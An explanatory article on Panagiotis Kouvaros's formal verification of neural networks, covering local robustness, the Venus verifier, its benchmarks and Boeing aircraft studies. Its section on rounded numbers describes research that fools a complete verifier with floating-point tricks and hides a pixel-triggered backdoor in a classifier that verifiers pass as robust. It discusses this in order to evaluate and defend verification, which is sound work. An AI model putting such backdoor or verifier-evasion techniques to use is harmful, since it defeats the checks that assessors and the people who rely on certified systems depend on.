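# Panagiotis Kouvaros on what formal verification can certify for AI systems

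## Who Panagiotis Kouvaros is and what he says verification can prove

Panagiotis Kouvaros is a computer scientist who works on the formal verification of AI systems. He builds programs that prove or refute precise statements about what such a system will do. He is an assistant professor at the University of Limassol in Cyprus and a co-founder of Safe Intelligence, a company that grew out of Imperial College London and sells verification software.

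Testing checks a system's output on one input at a time, while formal verification can prove something about every input in a set, even an infinite one. The proof needs a specification, which states exactly what it should show. For a neural network, the specification usually consists of a set of allowed inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. A verifier can determine whether any allowed input produces an unacceptable output. Whether the specification is the right one is a separate question, and much of the disagreement about this kind of work is about that question.

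### From robot swarms to neural networks

Kouvaros received his doctorate from Imperial in 2016, supervised by Alessio Lomuscio, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. His thesis was on multi-agent systems, not neural networks. These systems are groups of interacting programs or robots, and the thesis dealt with how to prove something about such a group without knowing how many members it has. The usual technique, model checking, explores the states a system can reach. It requires a fixed number of agents, and the number of states grows exponentially as agents are added.

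Kouvaros addressed this with cutoffs. A cutoff is a number of agents such that checking every group up to that size settles the question for groups of all sizes. In his 2023 overview of his research, *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, he acknowledges that the general problem is undecidable (no algorithm answers it correctly in every case) and that some systems have no cutoff. But he and Lomuscio found procedures that compute one for agents that communicate in certain restricted ways. Their tool MCMAS-P then verified aggregation and foraging algorithms for robot swarms of any size.

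In 2018 he joined the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, as a researcher at Imperial. During this period he worked on neural networks and, with colleagues, built Venus, an open-source verifier for them. He stayed on the programme until 2023, when he moved to Limassol.

He also has a commercial interest in verification. The CV lists him as Safe Intelligence's verification lead from 2022 and states that his research supplies several core components of the company's verification engine. The University of Limassol's staff page, *Dr Panagiotis Kouvaros*, describes him as co-founder and research consultant. Silverman's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* reports that the company raised £4.15 million in seed funding. Kouvaros's main 2025 paper on verification lists the company as an affiliation for all four authors.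 This interest matters little for the mathematics, which anyone can check, but more for the claim that companies ought to verify their networks before using them, since Safe Intelligence sells the means of doing so.

### The argument for analysis before deployment

Most of Kouvaros's papers have co-authors, but he speaks only for himself in the 2023 overview and in *Panagiotis Kouvaros awarded prestigious IJCAI Early Career Spotlight Award*, an interview that his Imperial research group, SAIL, published the same year. Both make the same argument, and a co-authored 2025 paper adds a step to it.

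The case for verification begins with the fragility of neural networks, which can classify an image correctly and then misclassify a copy that looks identical to a person. In the interview, Kouvaros says that he and his colleagues commonly found this brittleness when they analysed industrial models, including networks from Audi and Boeing. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026), which Kouvaros co-wrote, gives a later example. It describes a network that draws a box around a runway in a photograph. The box's score is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area that the two cover. The score fell from 0.89 on the original photograph to 0.11 on a slightly altered copy, so the network had in effect lost the runway.

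In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues grant that testing and simulation help, but write that they "fall short of providing the deterministic guarantees" that certification and deployment typically require. A single image can be altered in infinitely many ways and a tester can try only finitely many of them, so the runway failure might be among those left untested. Kouvaros concludes in the interview that AI needs "principled analysis" before deployment.

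The premise that networks are fragile is better supported than the premise about certification. The evidence for fragility is about as solid as evidence in this field gets, because anyone with the network can run a counterexample (a specific allowed input on which the network violates the specification) and confirm it. The 2025 paper states the certification premise in half a sentence and cites no certification rule, so a reader cannot tell which regulator wants a deterministic guarantee or what it should guarantee. Kouvaros asks only for analysis before deployment. He does not claim, in either the overview or the interview, that a network which passes the analysis is safe to deploy.

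He is open about how far the methods fall short. Although Venus had by then scaled to networks with millions of nodes, the overview ends by calling scalability "the main challenge to overcome" before verification can handle systems such as autonomous vehicles. It adds that such systems need richer specifications than the ones it discusses, including robustness to semantic perturbations, which change what an image shows rather than only adding noise to its pixels.

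Verification is also limited when a network's outputs change its surroundings and therefore its next inputs, as in any vehicle that steers itself. Kouvaros reports that for these closed-loop systems, even whether the system can ever reach a given state is undecidable. He and his colleagues therefore considered only what can happen within a fixed number of steps. Such a proof can show, for example, that a vehicle avoids a collision for the next ten steps, but it does not cover the eleventh.

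Three years later, the runway work faced the same obstacles. Brückner and colleagues handled images with a single object and checked 50 correctly classified images per dataset, because a complete check can take minutes per image. They replaced one common type of layer with another that is easier to analyse. They left out newer versions of the same detector family, whose components, including attention layers, "remain highly challenging for current verifiers".

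### The verification problem and local robustness

All of this work on networks rests on one definition. Write f for the network, X for the set of allowed inputs and Y for the set of acceptable outputs. The verification problem, as Kouvaros and colleagues define it, is to establish whether

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y.

Both sets must be describable by finitely many linear constraints, such as "this pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6" or "the first output exceeds the second". Any connection to safety or images comes from the choice of X and Y, not from the definition.

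The most common choice gives local robustness, the property that a network's decision stays the same for every small change, of a stated kind and size, to one given input. Take an image x₀ to which the network assigns class c, and a perturbation radius ε, the largest change that the check allows. Then

X = {x′ : x₀ − ε ≤ x′ ≤ x₀ + ε}

Y = {y : yᵢ < y_c for every class i other than c}.

The first line allows each pixel's value to change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others, a perturbation known in the literature as white noise. The second line requires class c to keep the highest score. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, X contains every image whose pixels are all within 0.01 of the original's.

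Other kinds of change can be expressed in the same form. To check robustness to brightness, one can place a layer in front of the network that takes a single number and adds it to every pixel of x₀. The verifier then perturbs that number instead of thousands of pixels.

The property is local because it belongs to a network together with one image and one radius. A proof for one photograph of a runway implies nothing about the next photograph, and a study that verifies 50 images has solved 50 separate problems. The definition also doesn't mention the true class, so a network can satisfy it by giving the same wrong answer for x₀ and every image within the radius. For this reason, studies usually start from images that the network already classifies correctly.

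### Sound, complete and incomplete: a worked example

Verifiers differ in what their answers are worth. A network small enough to analyse by hand shows how. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

ReLU, the most common unit in the networks that Kouvaros studies, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.05. This holds because y is zero until x reaches −0.5, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5, and then stays at 1. A sketch is enough to see this with two units but not with a million, so for large networks a verifier has to compute limits on the output by some general method.

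The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. The input of the first unit lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so its output lies between 0 and 1.5. The output of the second lies between 0 and 0.5. The largest output of the first minus the smallest output of the second is 1.5, which is above 1.05, so the method proves nothing. But these two extremes never occur together, because the first unit outputs 1.5 only at x = 1, where the second outputs 0.5. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the units as unrelated, although both depend on the same x.

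A better method keeps x in the calculation and encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Both units here are unstable: each is on for some allowed inputs and off for others. (A stable unit needs no approximation, since it is already a straight line over the allowed range.) The first unit never rises above the line 0.75(x + 1), which joins its values at the two ends of the range. The second never falls below the line λ(x − 0.5), for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Subtracting one from the other gives

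y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − λ(x − 0.5).

Verifiers can choose the slope λ, and they typically search for a good one by gradient descent, as Kouvaros and colleagues note. With λ = 0, the limit is again 1.5. With λ = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the limit drops to 1.125, the lowest that any slope gives. This is much closer to the true value but still too high.

Splitting the problem at x = 0.5 shows whether the specification holds. Below that point the second unit is off, so y equals ReLU(x + 0.5), which is at most 1. Above it both units are on, so y = (x + 0.5) − (x − 0.5) = 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the specification holds.

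All three calculations are sound. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, and neither 1.5 nor 1.125 understates the network's maximum output. Testing gives no such guarantee. If the specification were y ≤ 0.9, which is false, and a tester tried ten values of x, all below 0.4, every test would pass.

The interval and straight-line methods are incomplete, meaning they may fail to prove a true property, usually in exchange for speed. Their failure here is not evidence that the network violates the specification. The figure of 1.125 would be a spurious counterexample if read as a violation, because no allowed input produces it. The straight-line method would have been enough to prove a specification of y ≤ 1.2.

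Splitting makes a verifier complete, meaning that it always returns a correct yes or no given enough time and memory. For the false specification y ≤ 0.9, it would return x = 0.5 as a counterexample, and running the network on that input would confirm it. In the detector work, the method of Brückner and colleagues returns "robust", "non-robust" or "unknown", and it becomes complete only when they combine it with a verifier that splits, such as Venus.

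The small network can also be framed as a robustness problem. Let x₀ be 0 and ε be 1, and suppose one class always scores 1.05 while its only rival scores y. Proving that y stays below 1.05 proves that the decision never changes.

Complete verification can require a lot of computation, which explains why Kouvaros lists scale first among the difficulties. One split was enough in this example, but each unstable unit can be on or off, so 50 of them allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. Good bounds let a verifier discard most combinations without examining them, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

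### Where his claims stop

A radius ε makes sense for pixels and sensor readings because they are numbers that one can change slightly. It has no obvious counterpart for a sentence, and Kouvaros does not appear to have offered one. dblp's bibliography page, *Panagiotis Kouvaros*, runs to April 2025 and lists no titles on language models, advanced AI or regulation. His published claims concern perception, control and multi-agent systems, except for a 2025 paper on decision-tree models. The broadest ambition on record is his "broader mission of safely integrating AI into society", which is the university's phrase, from an announcement carried by the Cyprus Mail.

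His company has been more forthcoming. When it announced its funding in 2025, Startups Magazine reported that some of its techniques would apply to language models "at a later stage". A year later its chief executive, Steven Willmott, was less hopeful. In *Spec27*, which introduced a new product for AI agents, he wrote that verification techniques developed for images and tables "don't translate well" to applications built on language models, even narrow ones, because the models and their input spaces are so large and the tester often has no access to the model. He added in a reply that a tiny shift in the input may cause a massive shift in the output.

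The product instead generates test cases from a written specification of what an agent should do. Willmott (2026), in *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With A Brain the Size of A Planet*, called this approach "analogous" to the company's work on vision. Willmott was speaking for the company, and Kouvaros may see it differently. But by the standard that Kouvaros and his co-authors set in 2025, running generated test cases is still testing, which gives no deterministic guarantee.

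## The Venus verifier on small networks: what a complete answer means

Venus turns the verification problem into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues introduced the tool in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (2020). They compared it only with other complete verifiers because, they wrote, complete methods "provide full guarantees on the correctness of their outputs". Whether that is true of Venus depends on what it computes and what arithmetic it uses.

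### One unit, four inequalities

The optimisation problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. Most of a network is already linear, and only the ReLUs need special treatment. Venus first computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each unit's input z. These limits show which units are stable, and for those the output a is simply z or 0. For an unstable unit, Venus adds a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities known as the "big-M" encoding:

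a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u·δ

a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

When δ = 0, the unit is off. The first and third inequalities force a to be 0, and the second then rules out any positive z. When δ = 1, the unit is on. The second inequality requires a ≥ z and the fourth becomes a ≤ z, so a = z. Venus adds constraints that describe the allowed inputs and an unacceptable output. Any solution to the full set of constraints contains a counterexample. If there is no solution, the specification holds.

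The solver first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. In the previous section's worked example, the first unit had z = x + 0.5, l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. The relaxed inequalities allow that unit's output to be at most 0.75(x + 1), which is the straight line used there. If the relaxed problem has no solution, the specification holds. Otherwise the solver picks one δ, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and treats each copy the same way. This method is called branch and bound, and with n unstable units it may have to consider 2ⁿ cases.

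### Dependencies between units

What Botoeva and colleagues added is a way to rule out some of those cases in advance. Sometimes the state of one unit forces the state of another, which they call a dependency. Their example is a network with two layers of two units each. In layer 1, the first unit outputs something between 0 and 2 and the second something between 0 and 1. The first unit of layer 2 receives the difference between the two, which lies between −1 and 2, so it is unstable. Now suppose that the second unit of layer 1 is off. It outputs 0, and the unit in layer 2 receives at least 0 − 0 = 0 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. Its input can't be negative, so it is on. (The caption to the figure in the paper has this unit "inactive", which the calculation contradicts.)

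Two unstable units have four combinations of on and off, and this dependency excludes the one in which both are off. It therefore removes a quarter of all cases, however many other units there are. With ten unstable units, it removes 256 of the 1,024 cases. Venus passes the dependency to the solver as one more constraint, which in this example requires the two units' δs to add up to at least 1. The constraint also excludes fractional solutions, such as both δs at 0.4, so it tightens the relaxed problem.

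Reductions of this kind don't necessarily stop the exponential growth. If 50 unstable units formed 25 separate pairs with one dependency each, about 850 billion out of a quadrillion cases would remain.

Few dependencies hold across the whole input set. Venus therefore looks for them during the search, when the solver has already fixed some units and the limits on the rest are tighter. This analysis takes time, so on the network for handwritten digits, Venus did best when it ran the analysis at roughly one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities the solver gave it.

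Venus can also cut the range of an input in half and verify the halves separately. That works well for a network with five inputs, but a small greyscale image has 784 pixels, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of cuts.

### The 2020 experiment

Botoeva and colleagues tested Venus on three sets of networks, all tiny by current standards. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs and checked local robustness at a radius of 0.05. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the network had hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 ReLUs, and the radius was 0.01. The third set, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks of 300 ReLUs that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their specifications concern this advice rather than robustness around an image. Each query had a one-hour limit on a four-core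 desktop computer.

| Queries solved | MNIST (100) | CIFAR-10 (100) | ACAS Xu (172) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venus | 100 | 100 | 170 |
| Neurify | 65 | 76 | 167 |
| Marabou | 0 | 0 | 156 |
| NSVerify | 95 | 100 | 6 |

A query counts as solved whether the answer is a proof or a counterexample. Venus solved all 100 queries on MNIST, but the network might still have failed on many of those images.

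The table slightly overstates Venus's advantage. Neurify failed 35 times on MNIST because it ran out of memory on a machine with 16 GB. Marabou's recorded time on each image set is exactly 24 hours, the overall limit. Just 24 one-hour failures would have reached that limit, so its zeros may reflect far fewer than 100 attempts.

It is also hard to credit dependency analysis with most of Venus's lead. NSVerify, which uses a plain MILP encoding, solved nearly as many image queries, though Venus was faster by a factor of 4.5 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10. When Botoeva and colleagues switched on the components of Venus one at a time, the big-M encoding alone solved 98 MNIST queries in 13,555 seconds. Adding dependency analysis cut the time to 9,729 seconds, but the number solved stayed at 98. Adding a tighter encoding that other researchers had published in 2019 solved all 100 in 6,778 seconds, and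 using all the components together took 5,953 seconds. For the aircraft networks, Botoeva's team turned dependency analysis off and credited the gain over NSVerify to splitting the inputs.

*Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) introduced the next version, Venus2, which also uses dependencies to choose splits rather than leaving that choice entirely to the solver. Venus2 draws a graph of which units' states force the states of others, and splits on the unit with the most dependants. Fixing that unit fixes all of its dependants, so each half of the problem goes to the solver with fewer δs. If a chain of dependencies would require some unit to be both on and off, Venus2 discards that half. Building the graph takes time, so Venus2 does it only after ordinary branch and bound has run for a while without success.

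Venus2 solved all 336 problems within the limit of 30 minutes each, while the tool nnenum solved 293 and the original Venus 275. The difference was largest on a six-layer MNIST network at radius 0.05, where Venus2 solved 25 of 25 problems and the original Venus solved 3. Venus2 solved 18 of those 25 when Kouvaros and Lomuscio had it pick units at random instead, and this comparison is much better evidence for the idea than the 2020 figures. On the aircraft networks, nnenum also solved every problem and was about six times faster than Venus2.

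Venus had lost its lead by 2021. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that Venus2 came seventh, with 189 points against the winner's 780. Venus2 entered only three of the eight scored benchmarks, which limited it to 300 points. It also did not use a graphics processor, and tools that did generally performed better.

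### "Full guarantees" and rounded numbers

The guarantee rests on a theorem by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, who prove that their procedure answers yes exactly when f(x) is in Y for every x in X. *Venus*, Imperial College London's page on the tool for the DARPA programme, accordingly describes it as "sound and complete". But the theorem is about a function on real numbers, and it assumes that the solver settles each sub-problem correctly. Solvers and deployed networks both use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results.

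A 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits. A computer that works out 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ from left to right gets 0, because the 2020 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰. If the computer subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 2020, it gets 2020.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network around this effect. It has one input between 0 and 1. When the input is at most 0.5, one unit computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge weight such as 10¹⁷. The unit should then output 1, which puts the lower half of the range in a different class from the upper half. A solver that adds the numbers in another order gets 0 and finds only one class in the whole range. The network's designer can make sure the deployed version uses the order that gives 1.

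The researchers ran MIPVerify, a complete verifier that also uses MILP, on this network to check whether any input in the range gets a different class from 0.75. At least one does, but MIPVerify reported none with each of three solvers, including Gurobi, at every setting they tried. Weights of 10¹⁷ are easy to spot, so the researchers also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers of ordinary-looking weights. At the smallest ω they tested, MIPVerify gave the wrong answer with all three solvers on more than nine in ten of these disguised networks, and at larger values it did so on all of them.

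They then hid the trick in a real digit classifier as a backdoor. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its answer by one digit. At a radius of 0.1, anyone can brighten that pixel enough in any image, so the network is robust on none of them. MIPVerify reported errors on 4.38% of images, the same as for the network without the backdoor. Two standard attack programs, which search for bad inputs but can't prove there are none, did find the backdoor, one of them on over 90% of images. Both missed it when the researchers changed the trigger to a pattern of nine pixels.

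Zombori and colleagues neither tested nor cited Venus. They briefly tried other verifiers, with mixed results. ReluVal, which uses interval arithmetic, was not fooled by the simple network but could not run on the larger one. Neurify reported all 1,000 backdoored examples as safe. Nnenum reported 180 of 980 as safe and gave no answer on the rest.

Venus probably shares the weakness. It uses the same kind of encoding as MIPVerify and the same solver, Gurobi, and the competition report lists its arithmetic as ordinary 64-bit. Rounding could also distort the limits Venus computes for each unit. If an upper limit that should be 1 came out as 0, Venus would treat the unit as permanently off and the solver would never examine it. This is an inference from Venus's design, since nobody appears to have run the attack on it.

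This gives little reason to doubt the 2020 results. Botoeva and colleagues trained the image networks themselves, and training does not normally produce weights that cancel at 10¹⁷. Zombori and colleagues found that randomly changing every weight of the clean digit classifier by up to one part in a billion left its accuracy and verified error rate unchanged. They proposed the same change as a defence. It permanently disables the backdoor in about half of cases, and in the rest the backdoor still works but MIPVerify detects it, on 98.3% of images in their test. They offered this only as a defence against their own attack and expected other attacks to be possible.

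The attack matters most in certification, the use Kouvaros and his co-authors have in mind, because a supplier hands the network to an assessor and may have reasons to want it to pass.

### Safer rounding and checkable proofs

The most direct repair is for the verifier to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the true value always stays between them. Of the twelve tools in the 2021 competition, Bak and colleagues list only ERAN as doing this. They say it can take up to 64 times as long as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and it does not cover calculations done by the external solver. That exception seems to matter, because a version of ERAN that calls a MILP solver wrongly passed 33 of the 980 backdoored images in the trials by Zombori and colleagues.

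Kouvaros knew of the problem. His CV lists a 2022 master's project by Hao Huang, "Sound Interval Arithmetic for Neural Network Verification on GPUs", which he supervised with Lomuscio. Judging by its title, the project was about keeping this protection while using graphics processors for speed. A student project is a modest response, but it suggests he did not think the theorem settled the matter.

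Another approach is to have the verifier produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. Counterexamples are already easy to check, but a "yes" answer is harder because it means that no counterexample exists. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proofs of "yes" answers to Marabou. Each proof is a tree that records the verifier's search. Each fork is a split on one unit, and each end point has a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.

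The worked example shows an end point. Suppose the verifier has split on the second unit and is working on the half where that unit is on. There the first unit outputs x + 0.5 and the second x − 0.5. Multiplying the first equation by 1 and the second by −1 and adding them gives y = 1, which contradicts any claim that y exceeds 1.05. The checker only has to do this sum, however the verifier found the multipliers.

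The difficulty is that the tree can grow exponentially with the number of units. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, observed that Marabou stores many intermediate facts that are not needed for its final argument. They trace backwards from each contradiction and delete the facts it does not depend on. Their best method cut proof size by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and checking time by 30% to 88%, but it added 7% to 20% to verification time.

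The checker has to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and itself used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in a language that lets developers prove the checker correct. Marabou's 2022 proofs left out its preprocessing step, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024) notes that proof production worked with only some of the tool's features. The algorithms published for Venus return a yes or a no, without a certificate.

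Such proofs also guard against ordinary programming errors, which are probably a more common danger than sabotage. In the 2021 competition, several tools contradicted one another, and the organisers had no independent way to tell which was right. They considered using a majority vote, or penalising a tool only if it disagreed with all the others. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) offers a better test, a set of problems with hidden counterexamples, so any verifier that reports a proof for one of them must be wrong.

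A correct proof about the real-number network may not hold for the deployed one. Without exploiting the verifier's own arithmetic, an attacker can design a network that is harmless in exact arithmetic but whose classes flip under a particular machine's rounding. Every verifier that reasons correctly about the exact network will pass it. Rounding can also change a network's behaviour without an attacker. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a unit whose output should never fall as its input rises but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

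Zombori and colleagues conclude that a reliable verifier must model the exact implementation, including the order of additions, and that its answer then holds only for that implementation. On parallel hardware the order can change between runs, so a proof would have to cover every order that might occur. Attempts to verify a network's code directly with tools made for ordinary software have had mixed results so far. For now, a "no" from Venus is more useful than a "yes", because an engineer can run the counterexample on the deployed system and see whether it fails.

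## Boeing's aircraft networks: local robustness as a safety requirement

Boeing built several prototype networks for the DARPA programme Kouvaros worked on. One recognises obstacles in an aircraft's path and another predicts collisions during landing. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used Venus to check both networks for local robustness.

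### The obstacle detector

Boeing trained the detector on images of people and ground vehicles. It held back its images of aeroplanes to test whether the network would flag a kind of object it had not been trained on. The network gives each image a "vehicle" score and a "person" score. If either score reaches its threshold, the network reports that label; otherwise it reports a novel object.

The network has about 100,000 neurons, and each image consists of 195,075 numbers, compared with 784 for a handwritten digit. At first Venus ran out of memory or time while building the optimisation problem. Kouvaros and his co-authors rewrote that step to use the fact that each unit in a convolutional network depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. They then picked 20 correctly classified images at random and ran Venus on each with a two-hour limit.

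| Radius | Robust | Not robust | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

On average, a proof took about 45 minutes and finding a counterexample took more than an hour. In one counterexample, at radius 0.01, the network reported a vehicle as a novel object.

These radii are very small. An ordinary digital photograph has 256 levels of brightness per colour. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart, so the radius at which all 20 images passed is about a fortieth of one level. No other photograph in that format lies within it, or within 0.001. Only the largest radius takes in other photographs, and there Venus proved nothing. (The paper doesn't state the scale, but if values ran from 0 to 255 the radii would be smaller still.)

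Any claim about the whole detector also has to generalise from this sample. Even 20 passes out of 20 at the smallest radius show only, with 95% confidence, that at least 86% of the correctly classified images in the data set are robust at that radius. The guarantee is deterministic within each region, but the researchers still sample the photographs, as a tester would.

The sample left out images that the detector misclassified. Boeing chose the thresholds to balance false alarms, at 20%, against an overall error rate of 30%. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, recommend measuring verified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly and a verifier can prove robust. With 70% accuracy and 6 proofs in 20, the detector would score about 21% at radius 0.001. The true figure could be as high as 63%, because some of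 the images on which Venus timed out may be robust. Venus could probably have proved some of the misclassified images robust too.

### The landing predictor

The second network is for airports without a control tower. Its eight inputs are the position, heading and speed of the landing aircraft and of one other vehicle, and its output is the probability that they will collide. If the probability is above 0.75, the system rejects the landing and the aircraft makes another approach. Boeing trained the network on simulated landings, each labelled by whether it ended in a collision. The network has only 256 ReLUs, and Venus answered every query in less than a second.

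Kouvaros and colleagues checked 50 safe cases and 50 collision cases, all of which the network had predicted correctly. The safe cases were robust at every radius from 0.05 to 1.5. Of the collision cases, 48 were robust at radii up to 0.5, 47 at radius 1 and 45 at 1.5. Since a real fault may affect only one sensor, they also perturbed one input at a time by up to 1. This could change the decision in one of the 50 collision cases for seven of the eight inputs, and in three cases for the eighth, the other vehicle's speed.

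They suspect that some of these failures are not errors. If the other vehicle slows down enough to avoid a collision, the network correctly lets the landing continue. Local robustness still counts this as a violation because it requires the network's decision to stay the same even when the correct decision changes. They could have tested this by running the simulator from the perturbed states, but they report no such runs.

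Their explanation also casts doubt on the good results. If a change of this size can prevent a collision, it can presumably cause one. Some states near the 50 safe cases would then lead to collisions, and the network would provably miss all of them. It is hard to judge how likely this is, because the paper gives no units for the radius and applies the same number to position, heading and speed. A shift of 1.5 kilometres could easily turn a safe landing into a collision, but a shift of 1.5 metres rarely would.

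### Locating the runway

A later network helps an aircraft work out its position and orientation from a photograph of the runway. It marks 16 key points, such as the runway's corners, and a standard geometric algorithm uses them to calculate where the camera was. In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues extended Venus to handle this network, which has 75 layers, about two million parameters and 1.6 million non-linear units. The extended Venus applied quick, loose bounds first, then used slower, tighter ones only for units that were still unstable. An image counted as robust if all 16 points stayed on the same pixels. The researchers chose 20 images at random and allowed three hours for each check.

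| Change | Largest size | Robust | Not robust | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

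(Taken literally, the contrast test multiplies each image by a number between −0.05 and 0.05, which would turn it almost black. Presumably the paper means a factor within 0.05 of 1.)

Changing the brightness varies a single number, while white noise varies all 12,544 pixels independently, so brightness changes are much easier for the network to withstand and for Venus to check. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), a separate study of another runway network, also found that noise did considerably more damage than changes in brightness or contrast.

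The white-noise proofs show very little. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, adding 10⁻¹³ or even 10⁻⁸ to a mid-grey pixel doesn't change it. At the next radius tested, which was 100,000 times larger, none of the images passed. The network did better when the noise affected only small squares around the key points. At radius 0.01, every image was robust with squares of size 2, but none was with squares of size 64.

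The effect of these failures on a landing is less clear. The system shrinks each photograph from 4,000 by 3,096 pixels to 112 by 112, so moving a key point by one pixel corresponds to roughly 30 pixels in the original. Kouvaros and colleagues expect this to cause errors in the calculated position, because the geometric algorithm is sensitive to misplaced points, but they don't report how far the position moved for any counterexample.

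In SAIL's interview *Paper on verification of key point detection accepted at KR2023* (2023), Kouvaros said that Venus had provided "safety certificates" for these models. The term is generous for proofs that key points stay on the same pixels. His remark in the other SAIL interview, that brittleness was common in the industrial networks, is better supported by the results for the obstacle detector and the key-point network. The landing predictor fits it less well, since at least 45 of its 50 collision cases were robust at every radius.

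### The case against local robustness

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They do not mention Kouvaros, and much of their paper is about systems that certify each prediction while running, but their main argument applies to any proof of local robustness. A certificate gives a distance within which the network's answer does not change. People tend to read it as the distance to the nearest attack, which is correct only if the original answer was right. A network that gives the same answer to every input gets a certificate for all of them, and an image that an attacker has already altered can get one too.

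The Boeing studies avoid part of this problem because the researchers knew the right answers for their samples. In flight, there are no known answers to check the network's outputs against, and a certificate can't substitute for them.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that a certificate depends on how one measures change. The Boeing studies use ℓ∞, which belongs to the ℓp family of measures and takes the largest change to any single input. The objection has less force here, because an ℓ∞ proof also covers every change of the same size in the other ℓp measures. It still doesn't cover a speck of dirt on the lens that turns a few pixels from light to dark, or most rotations and shifts, which can alter many pixels a great deal without changing what the picture shows.

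The charge of "theater" is more about how people respond to guarantees than about the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they fear that a customer who hears "guaranteed" will neglect other precautions. They argue by analogy with privacy technology and don't present a case in which a robustness certificate misled anyone. Even so, "safety certificates" is the kind of wording that worries them.

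*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, written by eleven verification researchers, argues that the difficulty lies in the specification. Ideally, a specification for a camera would cover exactly the images that the camera might take in service. In most cases nobody can define that set mathematically, so researchers, lacking anything better, use small regions around the images they have. These regions leave out nearly all the photographs that an aircraft will take.

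The same paper divides a proof about a whole system into steps. For the runway system, the first step is to prove something about the key points, the second is to show that this keeps the position estimate accurate, and the third is to show that an accurate estimate keeps the landing safe. Kouvaros and colleagues took the first step, and only for the neighbourhoods of 20 images. Both Boeing papers also recommend monitoring systems while they operate, which might catch some of the inputs that the proofs don't cover.

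Better specifications are possible when a network's inputs have a plain meaning. The engineers behind ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks on which Venus was tested in 2020, wrote nine specifications. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This covers a range of situations and defines the right answer. The 2021 study reports only robustness, but the landing predictor's inputs are just as meaningful, so a rule such as "always reject the landing if a vehicle is this close and closing this fast" would have been possible. I expect Venus could check it quickly because the network is small.

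### The defence

Mangal and colleagues defend local robustness as a minimum requirement. They argue that if invisible noise can change a network's answer, the network must be relying on features a person would not use, which is a defect whether or not anyone exploits it. They doubt that a general notion of "looks the same to a person" can ever be precise enough for a proof. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

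They also prove that a network's accuracy under any attack within radius ε is at least its verified robust accuracy on ordinary inputs. The theorem assumes that inputs with different right answers lie at least 2ε apart, and that the right answer never changes within ε of an ordinary input. These assumptions are reasonable for photographs and small radii. But Kouvaros and his co-authors suspect that in the landing predictor's collision cases, the right answer changed inside the radius. If they are right, the second assumption fails for that network.

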